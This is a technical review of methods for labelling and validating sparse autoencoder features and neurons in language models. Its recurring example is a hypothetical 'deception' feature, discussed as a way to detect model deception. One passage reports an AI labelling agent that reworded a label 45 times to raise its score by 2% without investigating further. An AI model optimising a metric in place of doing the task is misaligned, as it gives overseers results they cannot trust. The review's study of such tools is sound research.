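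Labellers may also be tempted to stop at the first name that fits, which leaves them no reason to test it further. In a 2026 review of machine-written labels, Parkhamchuk and Payne found a feature that responded to nouns to do with television but was labelled as responding to the word "on". The two often occur together, so the wrong label would have fitted many of the examples. Another feature responded to recorded evidence, but it seemed to detect the word "video" until it was tested on sentences about music videos.

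Finally, the labeller often has to choose between a psychological name and a lexical one. "Deception" and "words like *secret*, *lied* and *hid*" may fit the same 20 passages equally well. The lexical name is dull, but the labeller can refute it with a few sentences if it is wrong. The psychological name matches the behaviour under study and is so vague that most counterexamples don't refute it. Nobody seems to have measured how often labellers prefer the psychological name without good reason. Wrongly choosing it is the more serious mistake, because only the psychological name seems to explain why the model gave a false answer.

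### The BERT illusion

Before researchers were using SAEs on language models, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that people very easily find patterns in sentences selected this way. They studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from four collections through it (Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels) and picked the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most.

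Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. On the Quora questions, for example, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking about the meaning of a song. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron with confidence.

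They also ran a blinded test. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the model's activation space, or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
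| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions were as easy to name as neurons, so being able to name a direction is not evidence that the model uses it. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that random directions are easy to name partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to resemble each other.

The annotators also contributed to the illusion. If disagreements are included, a single person found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction, although they did not all see the same directions.

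These figures don't carry over directly to SAE features, which are trained to be inactive on most text. The advice to check a label on a different collection of text still applies, especially when the labeller has read web text and the label will be used on a model's conversations with users.

### What the early ratings of SAE features measured

Early SAE papers relied heavily on human raters, mostly to compare kinds of units or dictionaries. In Bricken and colleagues' paper, one author scored 162 features and neurons under blinded conditions, rating 412 separate ranges of activation strength. The paper treated scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for feature ranges and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. Marks and colleagues had crowdworkers rate interpretability from 0 to 100, and random features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for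 random neurons.

Later comparisons of SAE designs used more raters. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) gave 150 features from one model to five raters and 192 from another to seven. The raters saw the features in random order, mostly without knowing which SAE or layer they came from, and judged whether each was interpretable: "yes" (2), "maybe" (1) or "no" (0). The gated design scored 0.13 higher than the old one, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters saw examples from the full range of activation strengths and gave three designs similar ratings.

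These blinded studies are good evidence that people find SAE features easier to name than neurons, but much weaker evidence that the names are right, because the raters mainly judged whether a feature had a clear explanation. The raters didn't know which kind of dictionary a feature came from. The studies weren't looking for a particular behaviour, such as deception, so the blinding didn't have to prevent bias from raters hoping to find one.

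The study designs also provide little evidence about whether two people would give a feature the same name. The totals in the gated-SAE study imply that each feature had only one rater, and the two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* inspected their features together. According to that paper, raters are likely to be too confident about some features and to miss the pattern in more abstract ones.

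### Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two raters independently label the same 100 features. Each labels 10 of them "deception", and 5 features get that label from both.

| | Rater B: deception | Rater B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: deception | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: something else | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 features, which sounds impressive. But both use the label rarely, so they would agree on most features even if they handed it out at random. The agreement expected by chance is

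pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible. With pₒ for the observed agreement,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a widely used convention, which *RDMA* (2025) applies to medical records, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as acceptable. In the table, 15 features received the label "deception" from at least one rater, and the other rater disagreed on 10 of them.

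The same correction leaves no agreement beyond chance on the random directions in BERT. The annotators agreed on 82% of them, but they never both said that a direction lacked a pattern, so kappa cannot be above zero.

Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly everything gets the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of items, yet kappa was only 0.067 because almost all the labels were "correct". The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa, which for two categories equals 2pₒ − 1. In the deception example, the adjusted kappa would be 0.80, which seems too high because it gives each of the 85 features that neither rater picked as much weight as each of the 5 that both picked. Publishing all four cells is best, because readers can then see where the raters agree.

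Agreement also depends on what the raters have to decide. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two researchers independently rate explanations of 40 features without seeing the automatic scores. Kappa was 0.826 when they judged whether an explanation was good enough, but 0.576 when they classified how the meaning of a feature's inputs related to the meaning of its effects. Raters have still more freedom when they name a feature from scratch. Kappa can only be calculated over fixed categories, so if one rater writes "secrecy" and the other "withholding information", someone has to decide whether those count as the same label, preferably without knowing which features are on the shortlist.

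### Machine labelling and its scores

Because dictionaries are so large, language models write most labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) have a model read 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and write a short description of the feature. They put the cost at about $200 per million features. A language model then scores each label, most often by detection or fuzzing.

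In detection, the scoring model receives the label and a mixture of passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A label that identifies the right words but not the right context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

The score depends heavily on the choice of non-activating passages. Suppose the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" is labelled "the word 'stop'", and the test uses 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones. The scorer correctly flags all 100 activating passages and wrongly flags perhaps 2 of the others, because few random passages contain "stop", so its accuracy is 99%. If all the non-activating passages contained "stop" in other contexts, the scorer would flag them too, and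 its accuracy would be 50%. EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

EleutherAI's early version of fuzzing used 50 correctly marked and 20 incorrectly marked passages per feature, and its scoring model failed badly on the incorrectly marked ones. A scorer that approved every passage would be right 71% of the time, so it is important to measure accuracy on each kind separately and then average the two results, which would give that scorer 50%.

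Automatic scores track human opinion to some extent. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale for how well they described particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores and 0.59 for detection scores. For *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's explaining and judging on 30 features. They matched 97.3% of its individual decisions, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. As with the two raters above, the people and the model agreed on nearly every item but less on which features were well explained.

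Detection and fuzzing test whether a label helps predict when a feature fires, so even a perfect detection score would not show that the feature drives the behaviour it is named after. If "deception" and "words about secrets" lead the scorer to flag the same passages, they get the same score, although only "deception" suggests a motive. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that the scorer is also an opaque model, so it is hard to know whether a high score reflects a good label or the scorer's skill at spotting patterns.

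These scores also don't measure what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing scores with a score for how well a description captures the effect of steering. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the two were slightly negatively correlated, so features with poor input labels tended, if anything, to have effects that were easier to describe. Liu, Li and colleagues studied features for which they had reliable descriptions of both inputs and effects, and found that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of them. A label based on top-activating examples will therefore often be wrong about the feature's effect even when it is right about its inputs.

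### Where machine labels fail and what experts add

Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activity, remain accurate for edge cases and weaker firings, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output, and be short enough to use. By these standards, 19 of the 50 labels (38%) failed:

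- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described inputs when the feature was better explained by the words it made the model predict.
- Two were factually wrong. One described "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were correct but too long or unclear, including an 89-word list of weekdays and times for a feature that responds to time information in formal event announcements.

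With a sample of 50 features, the rate for this SAE could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52% because of sampling error alone. The rate also depends on the criteria, since a researcher who cares only about accuracy would not count the last three. The seven labels that missed the feature's effect are the most worrying for claims about behaviour, because the activating examples give no sign that the label is incomplete.

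Parkhamchuk and Payne then asked interpretability experts to write labels using Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards, where they could also try their own prompts and steer the model. On 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58.0% on detection, compared with 85.1% for Delphi's. The experts had the best overall score on only one. In an earlier comparison by EleutherAI, one person labelled 35 features and did about as well as the language models, so human labels have no clear advantage on these scores.

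Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' labels were better and scored lower for that reason. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The expert noted that the feature also fires on "thus far" and "to date", and that label scored 59%. For another feature, the expert recognised that it predicts a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

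These examples support the argument, and so does an expert label that scored 30.5%. A useless label would score around 50%, so the scorer was probably misapplying that one consistently. However, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged quality by the same criteria that the experts had tried to meet, so their verdict is less independent than it looks. Some of the experts' labels may also have been too complicated to use. Still, it seems clear that experts contribute limits, exceptions and effects, and that detection and fuzzing scores barely reflect these, if at all.

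Optimising for the score makes labelling worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses, but on one feature it tried rewording the label 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

### SHIFT: hand judgement tested against an outcome

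Researchers rarely test hand judgements by acting on them. Marks and colleagues did so with SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They trained classifiers on the activations of two models to tell whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender.

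They then found the features that most influenced each classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B, and read their dashboards. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the person's profession, and removed them by setting their activations to zero. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Accuracy on profession in the balanced test set | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
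|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% |

The hand judgements clearly helped. Marks and colleagues also tried choosing the same number of features to remove by their measured effect on the use of gender, which required balanced data that SHIFT doesn't need. This gave 88.5% and 80.8% in the two models, so people reading dashboards did as well in one and nearly as well in the other.

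The comparison with random features is less informative than it looks. If those features came from the full dictionaries, most of them would have had little influence on the classifier anyway. A stricter control would remove 55 features picked at random from the 67 influential ones. On average, about 45 of these would be among the 55 that the researchers chose, so much of the benefit might come from ranking the features by influence rather than from reading them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators.

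The task was also easy. In later experiments on the Pythia classifier, removing only the 10 features from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model takes context into account, raised accuracy to 85.6%. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84%, but accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups was 58.5%, compared with 72.3% when only the 10 embedding features were removed. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies before training a classifier on an early layer gave 93.7%.

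SHIFT shows that people can recognise features for words like "she" and "her" and can predict that removing them will reduce a gender bias. These features were probably easier to interpret than most, since crowdworkers gave features from the biography task an average interpretability rating of 81.5. It is also correct to name features of this kind after words, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can tell a feature for deception from a feature for words about deception.

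### Blinding, decoys and rival names

Sampling across the whole range of activation is the most thoroughly tested remedy for these problems. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples alone scored lower on average, for both detection and fuzzing, than labels written from a random sample of all firings. The labels from top examples were more specific but missed many weaker firings. However, wider sampling sometimes produced labels too vague to be useful. A labeller can report a label's accuracy separately for each band of activation strength to show where it becomes inaccurate.

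Blind labelling is common in comparisons between dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* hid the source of 75 features behind the codes F01 to F75 and asked two language models to rate and name them. The two models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. When features are shortlisted for a claim about a behaviour, the labeller should also not know which behaviour it is. A colleague who hasn't been told could easily label the features from their dashboards, but none of the labelling studies described here tested whether this changes the names.

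Decoys make blinding more informative. The random sentences and random directions in the BERT study served as decoys and exposed the illusion. Paulo and colleagues similarly scored randomly assigned labels to see how well unrelated labels would do. Adding decoy features to a behaviour shortlist would be a natural extension, but it still needs testing. A researcher could mix 50 shortlisted features with 50 decoys and ask labellers to name them all. If labellers wrote "deception" for 20 of the shortlisted features and 3 of the decoys, the name would at least distinguish the two groups. If they wrote it for 20 and 15, the labels would mostly reflect what the labellers expected to find.

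The decoys should fire about as often as the shortlisted features and on similar kinds of text, or labellers will spot them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* matched its groups by firing rate for a similar reason. A clear difference between the two groups could still have a lexical explanation, since the shortlisted features might share a vocabulary that the decoys lack.

Using several raters is a well-tested way to measure disagreement, but few SAE papers do this for feature names. Feldhus and Kopf report that human evaluation of any kind is less common in this field than in related areas of language research. They propose a shared benchmark with agreed "gold" descriptions, which would let researchers check labellers against a standard as well as against each other. Raters can share a bias, so a high kappa is much stronger evidence for a label when they are also blind to the behaviour.

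To avoid stopping at the first name that fits, the labeller writes down at least one lexical alternative before settling on "deception", then looks for passages where the two names would lead to different predictions, such as a lie told in plain words or an honest article about fraud. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did something similar for one feature, testing four theories in five rounds. On average its labels scored no better than Delphi's, but this is a weak test of the idea because detection and fuzzing hardly reward a label for ruling out alternatives.

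## How the autoencoder's training shapes what there is to label

A labeller who works blind and tests rival names can still go wrong, because the SAE determines which features exist and when they fire. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Sometimes the solution that best meets this objective splits a concept among several features, or includes a feature that seems to represent the concept but doesn't fire on some examples of it.

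### Splitting

Precision is the share of a feature's firings that are cases of the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature fires. A labeller can estimate precision from a dashboard but not recall, because a dashboard leaves out the passages where the feature did not fire.

In feature splitting, several narrow features cover a concept between them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using tokens' first letters, which nobody can dispute. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature fired on tokens starting with lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with capital "L". If 70% of the tokens starting with L in either case were lower-case, the label "starts with L" on the lower-case feature would have perfect precision but a recall of at most 70%.

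Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless, because a researcher can still find all the parts. They train a classifier on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on, and count another part whenever the extra feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.) For L the score jumped when they added a second feature, but for N it barely changed. The same method would work for deception only with examples of every kind of deception. If a researcher collected only lies told to users, the method would probably miss a feature for forged documents.

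### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead. In another SAE for the same model, Chanin and colleagues found a feature, 6510, that seemed to fire on tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", where feature 1085 did.

Feature 1085 fires on variants of the word "short", so a labeller would probably name it after that word. But its decoder direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction. This component was only about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers ablated features on "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from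 the feature's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Write s for the "starts with S" direction and w for the direction that marks the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is s + w. Two features with decoder directions s and w can rebuild it if both fire at 1. One feature with decoder direction s + w can also rebuild it, provided the general "starts with S" feature switches off. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the single feature uses less total activation.

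In the main toy dataset, the general concept was present in 25% of inputs. The specific concept was present in 5%, always together with the general one. The average activity per input is therefore

without absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30

with absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25

Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, and SAEs trained on this data did learn the absorbed version. Their calculation leaves out the length of the decoder directions, but the loss that Templeton and colleagues used multiplies each activation by that length. The direction s + w has length √2, or about 1.41, so under that loss the penalty for the absorbed version would be 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27, which is still lower than the penalty without absorption.

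Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature fired at 1.00 on an input with only the general concept but at 0.22 on an input with both the general and the specific concept. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the second input.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest SAEs, and low precision and high recall in the least sparse. None of the SAEs matched a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted a case only if the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature had a much larger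 effect than the rest.

These experiments covered only spelling, so it is unclear how often absorption affects a concept like deception. If absorption does affect it, a "deception" feature might fail to activate on text about insurance fraud because an "insurance fraud" feature has absorbed the general deception direction. Ablating the "deception" feature would then leave that direction in place on those texts, and ablating the "insurance fraud" feature would also remove the general direction, which its label does not mention.

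### Compound features and missing ones

The pressure for sparsity can also merge unrelated concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Given three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The larger SAE's activations are sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

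To look for compound features in a real dictionary, researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features. It split the "Albert Einstein" feature into parts with labels such as "Science & Scientists", "Famous People", "German" and "Words starting with a capital E". A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts don't fully describe the features, though, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

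A "deception" label could likewise correctly describe when a feature fires without showing that the feature combines several components. If steering with the feature changed the model's answers, any of those components might have caused the change.

Smaller SAEs miss features that larger ones learn. In one comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of basic features, and advise researchers to try several.

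### Whether another training run finds the same features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

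Other researchers have found much more agreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What had to match | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% of features shared |
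| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% of features shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder only | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, several sizes | Decoder only | 94% of features matched |

The type of SAE explains some of this variation. Leask and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, which are more stable than TopK SAEs. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU SAE with almost no unstable features explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Longer training made the TopK SAE more stable, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

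Two features that match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 could still differ in ways that matter for a label, because each one's direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

A feature that one SAE finds and another misses may still reflect something real in the model. Suppose a model stores several concepts in one plane. Two SAEs may both find the plane but choose different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The unstable features in one run spanned much the same region of activation space as those in another, although the individual directions rarely recurred. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even at four unstable features for every stable one.

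A feature with a good label may not recur in another training run. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could still get high detection scores, but few features recurred between runs.

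Writing about "the" deception feature is therefore risky when the evidence comes from one SAE. A researcher can train several more SAEs with new seeds, look for a similar direction in each, and check that it fires on the same deceptive texts. If no single feature matches, a small group of features may still represent the original direction together. Agreement among the SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, is weaker evidence, because Paulo and Belrose learned that they were all started from the same seed. A feature that recurs in every run can still have the wrong label.

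### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with the ones an SAE learns. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

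In the more realistic version of the data, some directions were active far more often than others. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all the most frequent ones. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether an SAE had found the right features. When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

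These percentages don't apply to language models, partly because the artificial features were independent of each other. The bias towards frequent features is probably more general, and it makes rare behaviours harder to find.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding some parts at or near random values. The table shows results for one type of SAE with about 160 active features.

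| | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether swapping feature activations can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The SAE with the near-random decoder scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Both scores come from the easy version of the detection test, which uses random counterexamples.

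The probing result matters most for choosing features, because the test is essentially how researchers look for a feature before claiming that it drives a behaviour. The test picks the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how well that feature separates the two groups. An SAE with a fixed random decoder scored 0.69, where guessing scores 0.50 and the maximum is 1, because a dictionary of 73,728 features nearly always has some that happen to fit. So finding a feature that separates lies from honest answers is weak evidence that the SAE has discovered a deception feature.

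However, the baselines are less random than they sound. The near-random decoder had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting directions, so each direction could gain a perpendicular component of up to 0.6 (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Both SAEs with restricted decoders also had fully trained encoders, which learned when each feature should fire. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

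All these results are averages over many features or tasks, so they don't refute a claim about one feature that has passed its own tests. But a researcher can't support a feature's label by citing its dictionary's good average scores. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

### Evidence that common features recur

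*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic, or "atomic", features, with only a few active at once. It proves that, under some further conditions, an SAE with the right sparsity recovers the most common of these features. Larger dictionaries should keep them and add rarer ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets.

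They tested these predictions on two embedding models, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. The figure was at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding important directions, so similarity between the datasets probably doesn't explain all of the agreement between the SAEs.

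The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting or absorption will return in very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues followed a feature for text beginning with "a". On text beginning with "ab", its recall was 96% in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 features and 95% in the largest. For this feature, the dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest ones, so they suspect that many SAEs are too sparse. But Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to solve the problem. Their comparison stopped at about 65,000 features, so it doesn't rule out a recovery at larger sizes.

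Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with different random seeds share a smaller proportion of their features as dictionaries grow, but the number of shared features can still rise. For example, 42% of 32,768 is about 13,800, while 30% of 131,072 is about 39,300, although the two percentages come from different models.

The main limit is that the work studies embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. Most labelled features come from the residual stream of a model that writes text, where each token has a separate vector at each layer. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Their results are also strongest for common features. A feature for "music" is a good candidate for an atomic feature, but the theory offers much less assurance about a rare one, such as a feature for strategic deception in conversations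 with users.

### Labelling neurons instead

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they are parts of the model itself, so which neurons exist doesn't depend on a second network's seed, width or sparsity penalty. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate poles. The estimate depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job.

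Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. They evaluated the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model was right 95% of the time, but this was again the easy version of the test, with random text as the comparison.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions made up for 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that it was possible to repair. This is a harder test, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires and on what its activity does for the model.
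- **Writing inputs.** A language model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the description names something the neuron responds to, but a description that covers only half of the neuron's firings could also pass.

The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend focusing on these by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But removing them could still have a large effect on a rare behaviour without much changing the average loss on ordinary text. They also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

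Most of the earlier labelling problems remain. A search through all of a model's neurons will still find some that score well by chance, and a neuron can respond to the topic of the deceptive texts rather than to the deception. Labels based on a neuron's inputs can still miss its effects. Cammarata describes a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions until it was found to be often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the labelling tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

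Splitting also occurs without an SAE. Cammarata found that a small image model may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons for specific cars. This division is part of the model, so retraining an SAE can't remove it. A researcher who finds one "deception" neuron still has to find out which other neurons help represent deception, and which of all these neurons a particular false answer depended on.

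## Testing what a labelled feature responds to

Researchers can use a label to predict when a feature will fire, then test the prediction on texts the labeller never saw. The prediction is wrong if the feature fires where the concept is absent (a false positive) or does not fire where the concept is present (a false negative).

### Why top examples hide the missed cases

False positives lower a feature's precision, and false negatives lower its recall. Suppose 100 texts in a collection of 10,000 are deceptive, and a "deception" feature fires on 60 of those and on 1% of the rest. Its recall is 60%, but its precision is only about 38%, because it also fires on 99 texts that aren't deceptive.

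| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other texts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

The feature fires on 60 of the 100 deceptive texts, so its recall is 60%. It fires on 159 texts in total, so its precision is 60 / 159 = 38%. The 20 strongest firings could easily all be on deceptive texts, and the dashboard would then make the label look perfect. A labeller who also samples weaker firings will find some of the 99 false positives, but none of the 40 deceptive texts on which the feature didn't fire.

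Detection scoring uses texts on which the feature does not activate, but only 40 of those 9,841 texts are deceptive. A random sample of 100 would contain no deceptive texts about two-thirds of the time. To estimate recall, a researcher needs texts known to contain the concept and collected or written without looking at the feature.

Precision also depends on the mix of texts. On a balanced test set of 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, the same feature would have about one false positive and a precision of 98%. Its precision falls to 38% in the larger collection because honest texts are much more common there.

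### Features named after reasoning

The fullest test of such labels concerns features that Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) linked to reasoning in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*. They noticed that models trained to reason at length consistently use words associated with human reasoning, and hypothesised that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. To find the features active at those moments, they devised a score called ReasonScore. They report that amplifying these features induces reasoning behaviour and that the features exist only after a model has been trained to reason.

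*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also starts from words, keeping only features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely. This removes over 99% of the dictionary. The method then ranks the remaining features by how well they control the model. Steering with the chosen features raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that fires on words such as "think", "remember" and "must", but calls its interpretation of the feature only suggestive and does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

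A feature chosen for its link to certain words may simply detect or promote those words. Ma and colleagues, whose shortlists of enriched features appeared earlier, therefore set three criteria for a "genuine reasoning feature":

- **Reasoning specificity.** The feature fires reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
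- **Semantic invariance.** Its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words and keeps the logic.

Ranking features by enrichment tests only for specificity. The researchers tested the other two criteria by trying to produce false positives and false negatives.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

For each shortlisted feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and the two-token and three-token sequences with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 64-token pieces of general web text. In the simplest versions, they put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. Other versions used the longer sequences or added the words that usually come before a token.

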